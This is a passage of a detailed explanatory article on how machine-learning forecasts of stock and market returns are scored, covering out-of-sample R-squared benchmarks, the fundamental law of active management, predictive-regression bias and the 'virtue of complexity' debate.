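Random forests and boosted trees can forecast both stock returns and company earnings. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018) compared them with neural networks and ordinary regressions on the same US stocks. They scored all thirteen methods by out-of-sample R-squared, and their formula became a standard for later studies.

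### Thirteen methods on the same stocks

The data cover nearly 30,000 stocks from March 1957 to December 2016, with more than 6,200 in an average month. Gu and colleagues collected 94 characteristics of each stock, such as its size, recent returns and volatility, and turned each one into a rank between −1 and 1. They also multiplied every characteristic by each of eight economic series, such as the Treasury bill rate, so that its effect could change with the state of the economy. Adding 74 industry indicators gave 94 × 9 + 74 = 920 predictors. To avoid look-ahead, the use of information that was not yet available, they assumed that investors saw annual accounts at least six months late. (Their choice of the 94 characteristics still had the benefit of hindsight, as Lewellen's did.)

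Gu, Kelly and Xiu first fitted each model to data from 1957–74 and used data from 1975–86 to choose settings such as the number of trees. They tested the forecasts on data from 1987–2016, refitting the models each year with one more year of data.

A regression tree splits stocks into groups, such as small companies whose shares fell last month, and uses each group's average past return as the forecast. In a neural network, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The last layer combines these outputs into a forecast. Principal components regression condenses the predictors into a few averages before fitting a line, and the elastic net penalises large coefficients and drops many predictors. The table shows monthly out-of-sample R-squareds, in per cent.

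| Method | All stocks | Largest 1,000 | Smallest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, 920 predictors | −3.46 | −11.28 | −1.30 |
| Ordinary regression, 3 predictors | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Elastic net | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Principal components regression | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Neural network, 1 layer | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
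| Neural network, 3 layers | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Neural network, 5 layers | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

The ordinary regression with 920 predictors used the same information as the networks but overfitted badly. Trees and networks also capture interactions, in which the effect of one characteristic depends on another. In the three-layer network, for example, small stocks tended to reverse last month's return whether it was good or bad, while large stocks did so mainly after a good month. A model that allowed curved effects but no interactions had an out-of-sample R-squared of only 0.19 per cent.

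Gu and colleagues compared two methods by averaging the difference in their squared errors across stocks each month, then testing whether the monthly averages differed from zero. The three-layer network's advantage over the three-predictor regression had a t-statistic of 2.13, which is significant for a single comparison but not after adjusting for the twelve they made. Its advantages over principal components regression (1.19), the random forest (0.37) and boosted trees (0.21) could easily be due to chance, so thirty years of returns were not enough to show that networks forecast better than trees.

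### Three benchmarks

Gu and colleagues forecast excess returns, meaning a stock's return minus that of a Treasury bill. Their formula adds up squared errors over every stock and month in the test:

out-of-sample R-squared = 1 − sum of (excess return − forecast)² ÷ sum of (excess return)²

The R-squared compares each forecast with a forecast of zero for every stock. Forecasts of the whole market are usually compared with its past average return, but Gu and colleagues rejected that benchmark for single stocks because a single stock's past average is too noisy. Suppose a stock's true average return is 0.8 per cent a month and its returns have a standard deviation of 15 per cent. An average of 60 past months adds 225 ÷ 60 = 3.75 to the squared error, whereas a forecast of zero adds only 0.8² = 0.64. Forecasting zero therefore has an R-squared of 1.4 per cent against the past average, without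 any skill. In the real data, using past averages as the benchmark raised every method's R-squared by roughly three percentage points, with the three-predictor regression rising from 0.16 to 3.74 per cent.

A third choice of benchmark is the average return of all stocks on the same date. This average isn't known in advance, but subtracting each date's average return from the returns and its average forecast from the forecasts lets us test only how well the forecasts rank stocks and whether the differences between forecasts are the right size.

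In this example, stocks A, B, C and D earn 6, −4, 2 and 0 per cent, and their past average returns are −2, 3, 4 and −1 per cent.

| Forecasts for A, B, C and D | R-squared against zero | Against past averages | With the date's averages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 53% | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7% | 56% | 0 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 | 17% | 61% | 18% |

The second forecaster predicts the average return correctly but cannot distinguish between stocks. Its out-of-sample R-squared is 7 per cent when the benchmark is a forecast of zero. When the benchmark is past average returns, all three forecasters appear to perform very well, with similar R-squareds.

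### Credit for the level of the market

A forecast can beat zero by getting the level of returns right or by getting the differences between stocks right. On one date the reduction in mean squared error is

[2 × average return × average forecast − (average forecast)²] + (2b − 1) × var(F)

where b is the predictive slope and var(F) the variance of the forecasts across stocks. The second term is the comparison with the null forecast from the discussion of Lewellen's work. The first has nothing to do with ranking.

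If stocks earn an average of 0.8 per cent a month more than Treasury bills and their returns have a standard deviation of 16 per cent, forecasting 0.8 per cent for every stock in every month gives an R-squared, measured against a forecast of zero, of 0.8² ÷ (16² + 0.8²), or 0.25 per cent. That is higher than the three-predictor regression's R-squared and over half of the best network's. The return figures are illustrative, and no investor in 1987 knew what the average would be over the next thirty years, but a sensible guess would have achieved much of that R-squared.

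Returns on large stocks are less volatile, so the same kind of forecast has a higher R-squared. If returns average 0.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, its R-squared is 0.49 per cent. The level of market returns could therefore account for a good part of the high R-squareds among the largest 1,000 stocks, which Gu and colleagues take as reassurance that their methods do more than exploit small, rarely traded shares. The network's lead over the three-predictor regression, 0.70 per cent against 0.31 per cent, is better evidence, although some of that lead may come from predicting which months would be good rather than which stocks.

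The same caution applies to the results for annual returns. The four-layer network's R-squared was 3.60 per cent over a year, against 0.39 per cent over a month, and Gu and colleagues conclude that their models identify rewards that last for years. But in the example above, going from a month to a year multiplies the average return by twelve and the variance by about twelve. A constant forecast of 9.6 per cent would therefore have an annual R-squared of 2.9 per cent, which is higher than the three-predictor regression's 2.50 per cent.

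### The R-squared for ranking and scale

With each date's averages removed, the null forecast's mean squared error is the variance of returns across stocks, var(r). Dividing the second term above by it gives

cross-sectional out-of-sample R-squared = (2b − 1) × var(F) ÷ var(r)

If a forecaster multiplies the forecasts by the slope b, which is the best scale, this rises to its maximum:

b² × var(F) ÷ var(r) = (information coefficient)²

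The last step holds because the information coefficient is the slope times the forecast dispersion divided by the dispersion of returns.

Lewellen's fifteen-characteristic forecasts had a slope of 0.74 and a dispersion of 0.87 per cent, and monthly returns had a standard deviation of 14.79 per cent across stocks. The R-squared is (2 × 0.74 − 1) × 0.87² ÷ 14.79², or about 0.17 per cent. The best rescaling of the forecasts would have raised it to 0.19 per cent, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.044 between forecasts and returns. These figures are approximate because they treat the averages as if they held every month.

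Lewellen reports an average cross-sectional R-squared of 0.9 per cent, nearly five times as much, because this statistic is positive even in months when the forecasts ranked stocks backwards. The slope's standard error of 0.07 over 480 months implies that the standard deviation of the monthly slopes was about 2.1 times their mean. If the correlations varied as much, the average R-squared should be about 5.3 times the squared mean correlation, or 1.0 per cent, which is close to the reported figure.

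The formula also limits how widely forecasts can vary and still beat the null forecast. If their correlation with returns is 0.044, their dispersion must be less than 0.088 times that of returns, which here means less than 1.3 per cent a month.

### Predicted and realised returns

It is hard to tell from an R-squared close to zero whether forecasts are any good. Gu and colleagues also sorted stocks into tenths by forecast each month and compared the average forecast in each tenth with the stocks' actual returns, weighting companies by market value. Returns are in per cent a month.

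| Method | Lowest tenth: forecast | Realised | Highest tenth: forecast | Realised | Realised gap ÷ forecast gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, 3 predictors | −0.17 | 0.40 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 0.56 |
| Principal components regression | −0.68 | 0.03 | 2.02 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | −0.09 | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.95 |
| Boosted trees | −0.45 | 0.18 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 0.63 |
| Neural network, 1 layer | −0.38 | −0.29 | 2.19 | 1.52 | 0.70 |
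| Neural network, 4 layers | −0.12 | −0.52 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.12 |

The last column is a rough counterpart of the predictive slope. The four-layer network's forecasts were close to the right size, especially in the middle deciles. Stocks in the fifth decile, for example, had an average forecast of 0.72 and earned 0.69. The main error was in the lowest decile, where returns were lower than forecast.

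The random forest's forecasts were only about half as far apart as the returns that followed, while the boosted trees' forecasts were too far apart. The boosted trees had a slightly higher R-squared, 0.34 per cent against 0.33, but the long-short portfolio built from their forecasts earned only 0.99 per cent a month, compared with 1.62 per cent for the random forest's.

Gu and colleagues tried switching each year to whichever method had the best R-squared in the preceding validation years. This combination reached an R-squared of 0.45 per cent, higher than any single method's, but its value-weighted long-short portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.23, below the four-layer network's 1.35.

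The returns on the four-layer network's portfolio give some idea of how much of the network's R-squared came from ranking stocks. The portfolio earned 2.26 per cent a month with value weights and 3.33 per cent with equal weights. If returns had a standard deviation of 15 per cent across stocks, the calculation used for StockGPT's portfolio, with its multiplier of 3.5, gives an information coefficient between 0.043 and 0.063. Ranking alone could then have produced an R-squared of 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. The equally weighted return is the better basis for comparison because the R-squared also weights every stock equally, but it depends more on very small companies with erratic returns.

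### Why a correlation of 0.04 can be worth having

With a correlation of 0.044 and normal distributions, a forecaster who predicts whether a stock will do better or worse than average is right 51.4 per cent of the time. This accuracy is nearly worthless for one stock but may be useful across thousands, because the gains add up faster than the risks.

Take a bet whose profit has a standard deviation of 1 and an average equal to the information coefficient. With N independent bets of this kind, the expected profit is N times as large, but the standard deviation is only √N times as large. Grinold published the resulting relation in 1989, and fund managers call it the fundamental law of active management:

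information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio is the average return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that extra return, and breadth is the number of independent bets a year. An investor who makes 200 independent bets every month has a breadth of 2,400. An information coefficient of 0.044 then gives an information ratio of about 2.1. For comparison, Gu and colleagues report a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.51 for holding the S&P 500 over 1987–2016.

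### Bets that win and lose together

Bets on 200 stocks are rarely independent, because similar stocks tend to move together. If every pair of N bets has a correlation of ρ, their combined profit is as risky as that of N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent bets. At a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 bets are equivalent to 91 independent ones, and adding more stocks can never raise that number above 100.

Real correlations are not all equal. A technical appendix from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, calculates breadth from the whole correlation matrix. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, argues that earlier versions of the law gave no way to determine breadth for realistic portfolios and proposes a new formulation.

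*Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026), which extends Gu and colleagues' test to 2021, reports how often predictors are correlated across stocks. Among pairs of stocks with at least ten years of shared history, 62 per cent had market values with a correlation of at least 0.3 in absolute value. For betas, the share was 48 per cent. A model that relies on such characteristics will often change its forecasts for many stocks at once.

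*Active Risk and Information Ratio* avoids counting bets. It estimates the information ratio as the average information coefficient divided by its standard deviation over time, which already reflects how often the bets fail together. AlphaFocusIR's *The generalized fundamental law of active management* joins the two approaches:

information ratio = m ÷ √[(1 − m² − v) ÷ N + v]

where m is the mean information coefficient, v its variance over time and N the number of stocks. If v is zero, this is practically Grinold's relation. The table uses a mean coefficient of 0.04, and the ratios are monthly.

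| Number of stocks | Coefficient constant over time | Coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 3,000 | 2.19 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 0.50 |

Going from 100 stocks to 3,000 multiplies the ratio by 5.5 in the first case and by less than 1.6 in the second.

Lewellen's forecasts are closer to the second case. The slope in each month's regression is the return on a long-short portfolio that holds each stock in proportion to how far its forecast is from the average. The portfolio's monthly information ratio is therefore the mean slope divided by the slopes' standard deviation, 0.74 ÷ 1.53 = 0.48, or about 1.7 a year before costs. An investor with an information coefficient of 0.044 would get that monthly ratio from about 120 independent bets a month, far fewer than the thousands of stocks in the market.

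### What trading takes away

Grinold's relation also assumes that trading is free. Lewellen's slope implies that a stock whose forecast is one standard deviation above average earns about 0.64 percentage points more than average over the next month. If buying the stock costs 0.3 per cent and selling it costs another 0.3 per cent, almost nothing is left. An investor who held stocks for only a month would therefore trade only those whose forecasts were more than one standard deviation from average, which is about a third of them if forecasts are normally distributed. Trading costs matter less when forecasts change slowly, because the investor can hold each stock for longer and pay the costs once.

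The CFA Institute's version of the law allows for such limits with a transfer coefficient, the share of the unrestricted expected return that survives the restrictions on the portfolio:

information ratio = transfer coefficient × information coefficient × √breadth

Gu and colleagues found that the neural networks' value-weighted portfolios had a monthly turnover of 121 to 127 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for a portfolio sorted on company size and 173 per cent for one based on short-term reversals. If each trade cost 0.5 per cent of its value, the four-layer network's portfolio would lose about 0.6 percentage points of its 2.26 per cent monthly return. Shares in large companies cost less than that to trade and shares in small ones often cost more, so trading costs are a bigger problem for the equally weighted results.

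### Company size, period and horizon

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Returns with Machine Learning across Horizons, Firm Size, and Time*, found that machine learning works well for short-term returns, small companies and early data, but disappoints elsewhere. They tested eight models with 153 stock characteristics over 1972–2020. CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research* summarises their portfolio returns, before costs and after removing the part explained by six common factors. Portfolios that bought the top fifth of stocks and shorted the bottom fifth earned 10.2 to 19.2 per cent a year from monthly forecasts, but only 4.1 to 9.8 per cent from annual ones. Among large companies in 2001–20, portfolios based on annual forecasts lost 0.4 to 3.7 per cent.

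This looks like the opposite of what Gu and colleagues found, since their R-squareds were highest for large companies and annual returns. The benchmark probably explains part of the difference. Forecasting the level of returns correctly raises an R-squared measured against zero, especially for large companies and annual returns, but it doesn't improve a long-short portfolio. The periods and predictors also differ.

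The performance of Gu and colleagues' portfolios depended partly on small companies. The four-layer network's equally weighted portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 2.45 with all stocks and 1.69 without those below the 20th percentile of company size on the New York Stock Exchange. *Multilayer Perceptron Neural Network Models in Asset Pricing* (2025) describes a broader check on four machine-learning approaches, whose unexplained returns were 0.92 to 1.87 per cent a month with all stocks included. Profits fell sharply without the smallest companies, companies with no credit rating, or stocks near a rating downgrade. Deep learning's profits fell most, and many of the returns were no longer statistically significant.

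It is less clear whether the forecasts have become less profitable over time. In Gu and colleagues' test, the stocks with the lowest forecasts earned roughly the same as Treasury bills after 2000, so the profits in those years came mostly from the stocks with the highest forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, cites earlier evidence that predictors earn less once researchers have published them, which is consistent with both overfitting and trading by investors who read the research. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* repeats the test for 1987–2023 with a different set of characteristics. Plain networks with one to five layers had an average value-weighted Sharpe ratio of 0.94, compared with 1.15 to 1.35 in the original. The extra years, the new data or both may have lowered the ratio.

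### How later studies use the statistic

*Foreign Signal Radar* (2025), which forecasts daily US stock returns from foreign stock markets, uses Gu and colleagues' formula but applies it separately to each stock in each quarter. The resulting R-squared values therefore measure how well the forecasts track each stock over time, but not whether they can be used to choose between stocks on a given day.

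Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, choose both the model and the length of its training history as market conditions change. They forecast 17 industry portfolios for 1990–2016 and report an R-squared of 4.9 per cent against a forecast of zero. They justify this benchmark by citing Gu and colleagues' argument that past averages are too noisy. The argument is weaker here, because an industry's average return is much easier to estimate than a single stock's. If an industry earned 0.7 per cent a month with a standard deviation of 6 per cent, forecasting that average every month would give an R-squared of 1.3 per cent against zero. Capponi and colleagues also report a second version that removes this advantage by measuring returns from their average over the test period. Their 14 per cent improvement over the best fixed training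 history is also more reliable than the 4.9 per cent, because both methods are compared with the same benchmark.

In 2024, Han and colleagues adapted the out-of-sample R-squared to the cross-section, using a benchmark that ignores company characteristics. Knowing that stocks usually beat Treasury bills therefore does not raise a forecaster's R-squared.

*Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* also removes the average forecast, then fits one scale for the whole test period. The plain networks had an R-squared of about 0.2 per cent. Networks of 11 to 20 layers reached 0.33 per cent if each added layer adjusted the previous layer's output instead of replacing it. Nobody could have known the best scale in advance, so these figures are upper limits for that kind of rescaling. The calculation also omits the most extreme 5 per cent of forecasts each month, which are the ones a long-short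 portfolio relies on most. The averages exclude the deeper plain networks that gave every stock the same forecast, so the plain design looks better than it was.

*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that all such scores understate how predictable returns are, because no method can learn the true relationships from a limited history. Lewellen's forecasts show the size of the effect under simple assumptions. If their only fault was noise in the estimated payoffs, true expected returns had a dispersion of about 0.75 per cent, and knowing them exactly would have given a cross-sectional R-squared of 0.26 per cent instead of 0.17. The difference matters to economists who want to explain why stocks earn different returns, but investors can only trade on the forecasts that the available data allow.

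## Forecasts of the whole stock market: one outcome per month

Gu and colleagues could compare thousands of forecasts with outcomes every month. A forecast of the whole market has only one outcome per month, so the Fama-MacBeth procedure has no monthly slopes to average. The usual test is a single time-series regression of the market's excess return on the forecast made a month earlier.

The slope is much less precise with only one outcome per month. Its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of returns divided by that of the forecasts and by the square root of the number of months. *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios* (Guo and Wachter, 2026) puts the standard deviation of monthly American market returns at 4.78 per cent. If calibrated forecasts have an R-squared of 0.5 per cent, their standard deviation is about 0.34 per cent. After forty years, the slope's standard error is 0.64, and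 the 95 per cent interval around a slope of 1 runs from about −0.3 to 2.3. The slope for Lewellen's stock forecasts, tested over the same number of years, had a standard error of 0.07. A test of the market forecasts would need about 67 years of data for the expected t-statistic to reach 2.

A few crashes can also decide the result, because each month's effect on the slope is proportional to its forecast's distance from average multiplied by its return's distance from average. For example, if the forecasts for 240 months have a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, their squared differences from average add up to 60. A single month with a forecast 2 percentage points above average and a market return 20 points below average then lowers the slope by 2 × 20 ÷ 60, or 0.67.

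### Predictors that fitted the past

Economists have tried to predict the market with dividends, company earnings, interest rates, inflation and other variables. The typical study fitted a regression to the whole history and found a significant slope. Goyal and Welch (2004), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, asked whether an investor could have used these predictors at the time. They re-estimated each regression at every date using only earlier data, and compared its forecast with the average excess return up to that date.

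Of 51 regressions on annual data, 46 had a larger root mean squared error than a forecast equal to the past average return. The few that beat the average did not do so consistently across sample periods and data frequencies. Goyal and Welch had expected better results, because other researchers had discovered the predictors using data from many of the test years. One popular predictor, which compares consumption with wealth and income, also used data from after the forecast date, because its inventors had estimated its coefficients from the full sample.

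Campbell and Thompson replied in their 2008 article that no sensible investor would act on a forecast that shares will earn less than Treasury bills, so negative forecasts of the excess return should be set to zero. In an earlier draft, they had objected that the out-of-sample R-squared is often negative even when a predictor is genuine. Goyal and Welch answered that this measure was meant as a further check on predictors that had already passed the ordinary test.

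Guo and Wachter put a number on the statistical objection. Estimating an average from t months of data adds about 1/t of the variance of returns to the squared error. Estimating an intercept and a slope adds about 2/t. The difference is the predictor's handicap:

expected out-of-sample R-squared ≈ true R-squared − 1/t

With twenty years of data, a forecast can be expected to beat the past average only if its true R-squared exceeds 0.42 per cent. Guo and Wachter estimate that published predictors have an average true R-squared of 0.14 per cent, which is too low even with 500 months of data.

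Guo and Wachter test the 46 predictors in Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), the latest version of the Goyal and Welch study. With the data extended at both ends, only five of the 46 still have t-statistics above 2, and two or three might do so by chance. Slightly more than half have a negative out-of-sample R-squared. Campbell and Thompson's rule of setting negative forecasts to zero raises the median out-of-sample R-squared from −0.25 to −0.06 per cent. Capping high forecasts at twice the past average return raises it almost as much, to −0.09 per cent. Campbell and Thompson's rule therefore seems to work mainly because it removes extreme forecasts, whatever the economic case for it.

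Guo and Wachter then dropped the numerical forecast. For each predictor, they built a portfolio that buys the market when the predictor is above its past average and sells it short when the predictor is below. If the opposite rule would have made more money so far, the portfolio follows that rule instead. The size of the position depends on how unusual the predictor's value is, not on an estimated slope. The portfolios' average alpha, the return not explained by their exposure to the market, was 0.16 per cent a month, with a t-statistic of 4.57.

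This is good evidence that the predictors contained some information, though each contained only a little. The portfolios aim for a volatility of 5 per cent a month, so an alpha of 0.16 per cent corresponds to a yearly ratio of return to risk of about 0.11. The alphas were close to zero after the predictors were published. They were slightly higher in the years before the original studies' samples than within them, which counts against the idea that researchers had found chance patterns. More probably, investors read the studies and their trading removed the profits.

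### Why a persistent predictor looks better than it is

Even the ordinary slope can be misleading. Stambaugh (1999), in *Predictive Regressions*, analysed a predictor that changes slowly and whose changes are correlated with returns:

return next month = a + b × predictor + u

predictor next month = c + ρ × predictor + v

Here u and v are shocks, and ρ is the predictor's persistence. The standard example of a predictor is the ratio of dividends to share prices. Share prices are in the denominator, so the ratio nearly always falls in months when returns are high.

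Over a limited period, a slow-moving series seems to return to its average more reliably than it really does, because the average comes from the same stretch of history. If the ratio was high compared with that average, it must have been lower at other times, and often it fell afterwards. When it fell, prices were rising. A high ratio therefore seems to have predicted high returns, even if it predicted nothing. On average the estimated slope is wrong by about

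−(covariance of u and v ÷ variance of v) × (1 + 3ρ) ÷ T

where T is the number of months. Suppose both shocks have a standard deviation of 5 per cent and a correlation of −0.9, the persistence is 0.98, and there are 240 months. (The predictor is the logarithm of the ratio, so a shock of 5 per cent is a change of 0.05.) The covariance divided by the variance is −0.9, and the bias is 0.9 × 3.94 ÷ 240, or 0.0148. The predictor has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so when it is one standard deviation above average, it appears to add 0.37 per cent to the next month's return. The standard error of the slope is about 0.013. A worthless predictor will therefore have an average t-statistic of about 1.15 instead of 0.

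The bias carries over to a regression on forecasts if the forecasts are persistent and tend to rise in months when the market falls. Suppose the forecast is always a constant plus 0.02 times the predictor. The slope on the forecast is then the slope on the predictor divided by 0.02. The bias is also divided by 0.02, which makes it 0.74. The slope on the forecast will therefore average 0.74 rather than 0 if the forecast is worthless, and 1.74 rather than 1 if it is calibrated.

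Forecasts whose changes are unrelated to returns have almost none of this bias. The same is true of forecasts that change completely from month to month, unless the sample is very short. The bias also does not arise in the Fama-MacBeth procedure, because each regression uses a single date and so never compares a forecast with its own later average. When a forecaster re-estimates the coefficients every month, the formula is only a rough guide, and simulation is safer. For their regressions on overlapping returns, Goyal and Welch simulated predictors with the same persistence as the real ones to see how large a test statistic would arise by chance.

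### The Clark-West adjustment

A forecast that uses a worthless predictor will usually have a larger squared error than the past average, because the estimated slope adds noise. A test for equal squared errors is therefore biased against the predictor. Clark and West (2007) proposed adding the noise back. For each month, calculate

(benchmark's error)² − (forecast's error)² + (forecast − benchmark)²

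and test whether the average is above zero. The forecast's error is the benchmark's error minus the gap between the two forecasts, so the three terms simplify to 2 × benchmark's error × gap. The test therefore asks whether returns tended to exceed the benchmark when the forecast did. Han and colleagues' encompassing test asks the same thing when it checks whether the weight η on a new forecast is above zero.

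Suppose the gap averages zero with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the benchmark's errors have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and η is 0.3. The forecast's mean squared error is then 0.4 higher than the benchmark's, so its out-of-sample R-squared is −1.6 per cent. Adding back the mean squared gap of 1 gives a Clark-West average of +0.6. Over 480 months, this average has a standard error of about 0.46 and a t-statistic of 1.3, which would just be significant at the 10 per cent level in the usual one-sided test.

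So a forecast can pass the Clark-West test with a negative R-squared. The predictor has some relationship with returns, but an investor who used these forecasts unadjusted would have done better with the past average.

### What an R-squared of half a per cent is worth

Campbell and Thompson also showed that a tiny R-squared can matter a great deal to an investor. Take someone who trades off the mean of a portfolio's return against its variance, with risk aversion γ. This investor divides the market's expected excess return by γ times its variance, and puts that share of wealth in the market. Let S be the market's monthly Sharpe ratio. With a constant forecast, the average excess return on the whole portfolio is S² ÷ γ. With a calibrated forecast that changes each month, it is (S² + R²) ÷ [γ × (1 − R²)], because the investor holds more of the market when its expected return is higher. The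 proportional increase is

[R² ÷ (1 − R²)] × [(1 + S²) ÷ S²]

If S² is 1.2 per cent and R² is 0.5 per cent, this is 0.00503 × 84.3, or 42 per cent. With a risk aversion of 3, the average excess return rises from 0.40 to 0.57 per cent a month. The useful comparison is therefore between R² and S², which are both small.

Part of that gain comes from taking more risk, because the investor holds larger positions on average and the portfolio's volatility rises by 19 per cent. The yearly Sharpe ratio rises from 0.38 to 0.45, also an increase of 19 per cent. The calculation ignores trading costs and assumes that the forecast is calibrated, which is uncertain because the standard error of the slope is 0.64.

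The sign of the out-of-sample R-squared also matters to an investor who takes the forecasts at face value. If the market's risk is constant, the gain from switching to a new forecast, after a deduction for extra risk, is approximately the out-of-sample R-squared divided by 2γ, where γ is the investor's risk aversion. With an R-squared of −1 per cent, an investor with a risk aversion of 3 loses about 0.17 per cent a month.

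### Twelve thousand predictors, twelve months

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that market forecasters had been using much too small models. They started with 14 of Goyal and Welch's predictors and the previous month's market return. They then made new predictors by forming random weighted sums of these 15 and taking the sine and cosine of each sum. Their largest model had 12,000 such predictors, and they estimated it from as few as twelve months of returns.

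With more predictors than months, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly. Ridgeless regression uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and ridge regression shrinks the coefficients further. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou proved that, under their assumptions, accuracy and profits should keep rising as the number of predictors grows beyond the number of months.

In data for 1926–2020, most of Kelly and colleagues' models had clearly negative out-of-sample R-squareds. But a strategy that bought more of the market when the forecast was higher did well, and cut its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions. They conclude that R-squared is the wrong measure of a forecast's economic value, because it penalises forecasts that vary too much even when they point in the right direction. This is correct if we measure economic value by the Sharpe ratio, which does not depend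 on the forecasts' scale.

They report that the strategy improves the annual Sharpe ratio by about 0.47 over holding the market, with a t-statistic near 3, but 0.47 looks more like the strategy's own Sharpe ratio. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Kelly's set-up in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* and found a Sharpe ratio of 0.46 for the strategy and 0.51 for the market. The strategy was still useful, because its alpha had a t-statistic of 3.02. That t-statistic over ninety years implies that an investor could have raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to about 0.60 by combining the strategy with the market in the best proportions.

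#### An average of last year's returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out how the largest model forecasts from twelve months of data. When a regression has more predictors than months, its forecast is a weighted average of those months' returns, with more weight on months whose predictors resembled today's. With thousands of sines and cosines, the resemblance between two months is approximately exp(−2 × distance²), where distance is measured between their values of the original 15 predictors.

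Most of the 15 predictors change slowly, so the most recent months resemble today most. If last month is at a distance of 0.5 and a month half a year ago is at a distance of 1, their resemblances are 0.61 and 0.14. The forecast then depends mostly on the latest returns, so trading on it is a momentum strategy. If the predictors become twice as volatile, the distances double and the resemblances fall to 0.14 and 0.0003. The forecast moves towards zero, and the strategy sells. (The actual weights also depend on how much the past months resemble one another.) Economic predictors tend to become volatile around recessions, which may fully explain why the strategy sold around the 14 recessions.

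Nagel tested the explanation on artificial data. He first altered the returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. A model that learned from its data would have reversed its positions, but this one kept following momentum and lost money. He then scrambled the predictors to remove most of their information about returns, while preserving their persistence and the timing of their volatile periods. The strategy earned nearly the same alpha as with the original predictors. These experiments are strong evidence that the model did not learn its strategy from the twelve months of returns. The strategy was profitable in the historical data, but the experiments show that its profits came from momentum happening to work there.

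#### What is left after the past-year average

Guo and Huang's team found that, with an intercept included, the large model's forecasts stayed close to the average return of the past twelve months, which is an even simpler description of them. Kelly and colleagues had left out the intercept, so their model could not use the average return as a baseline and depart from it only on evidence from the predictors. The table gives t-statistics for the alphas of strategies based on each forecast.

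| | 1931–74 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-year average return | 3.00 | 0.93 | 2.70 |
| Large model with an intercept | 3.59 | 0.97 | 3.18 |
| The same, allowing for the past-year average | 1.49 | 0.24 | 1.46 |
| Kelly's preferred model, no intercept | 2.84 | 1.32 | 3.02 |
| The same, allowing for the past-year average | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.81 |

None of these strategies had a significant alpha after 1974. Over the full period, most of the large model's success disappears after controlling for the past-year average. That average is a simple momentum forecast, so this result is largely consistent with Nagel's account. The past-year average is also a much noisier benchmark than the average of all past returns, which Goyal and Welch used. Its estimation error alone adds about a twelfth to the squared error, so it is easy to match.

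Guo and colleagues also explain why a very large model can look better than a medium-sized one even when the predictors are worthless. If the predictors are also, for simplicity, unrelated to each other, ridgeless regression adds σ² ÷ (P/T − 1) to the squared error, where σ² is the variance of returns, P the number of predictors and T the number of months. With 10 per cent more predictors than months, the added error is ten times the variance of returns. With twice as many predictors as months it equals the variance, and with a thousand times as many it is about 0.1 per cent of the variance. The added error falls because the coefficients shrink towards zero, which brings the forecast closer to the average return. Statisticians use the term "benign overfitting" for a model that fits its training data perfectly and still forecasts well, but here the very large model forecasts no better than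 the average return does.

Guo and colleagues used the data to select a ridge penalty each month. In 48 per cent of months, this was the largest penalty available, which reduces the model to the average return. They also matched the returns with predictors from randomly chosen other periods. The correctly matched predictors produced a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, lower than about two thirds of the ratios from the mismatched predictors.

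They conclude that the predictors have no forecasting power, which goes a little beyond the evidence. The bottom right figure in the table, 1.81, is significant at the 10 per cent level. With one outcome a month, a small effect could easily go undetected. The tests do show that the large model's record gives no good reason to prefer it to the past-year average.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud defend the missing intercept by saying that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. But the model was fitted to returns divided by their recent volatility, and these scaled returns averaged 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel built his version of momentum after seeing their results,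 so nobody would have used it as a benchmark beforehand. That is a fair point about the choice of benchmark, but it doesn't apply to the plain past-year average, and it doesn't explain why the model kept following momentum in data where momentum lost money.

The theory is less in doubt than its use with twelve months of data. Nagel notes that a longer history would let the method look for similar conditions decades ago, but he doubts that even several decades are enough for so many possible relationships. Old data may also mislead. Capponi and colleagues derive a limit on forecasting error with separate terms for a model that is too simple, too little data, and data from conditions that no longer hold. A longer history reduces the term for too little data but can increase the term for outdated conditions.

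### Premiums read from option prices

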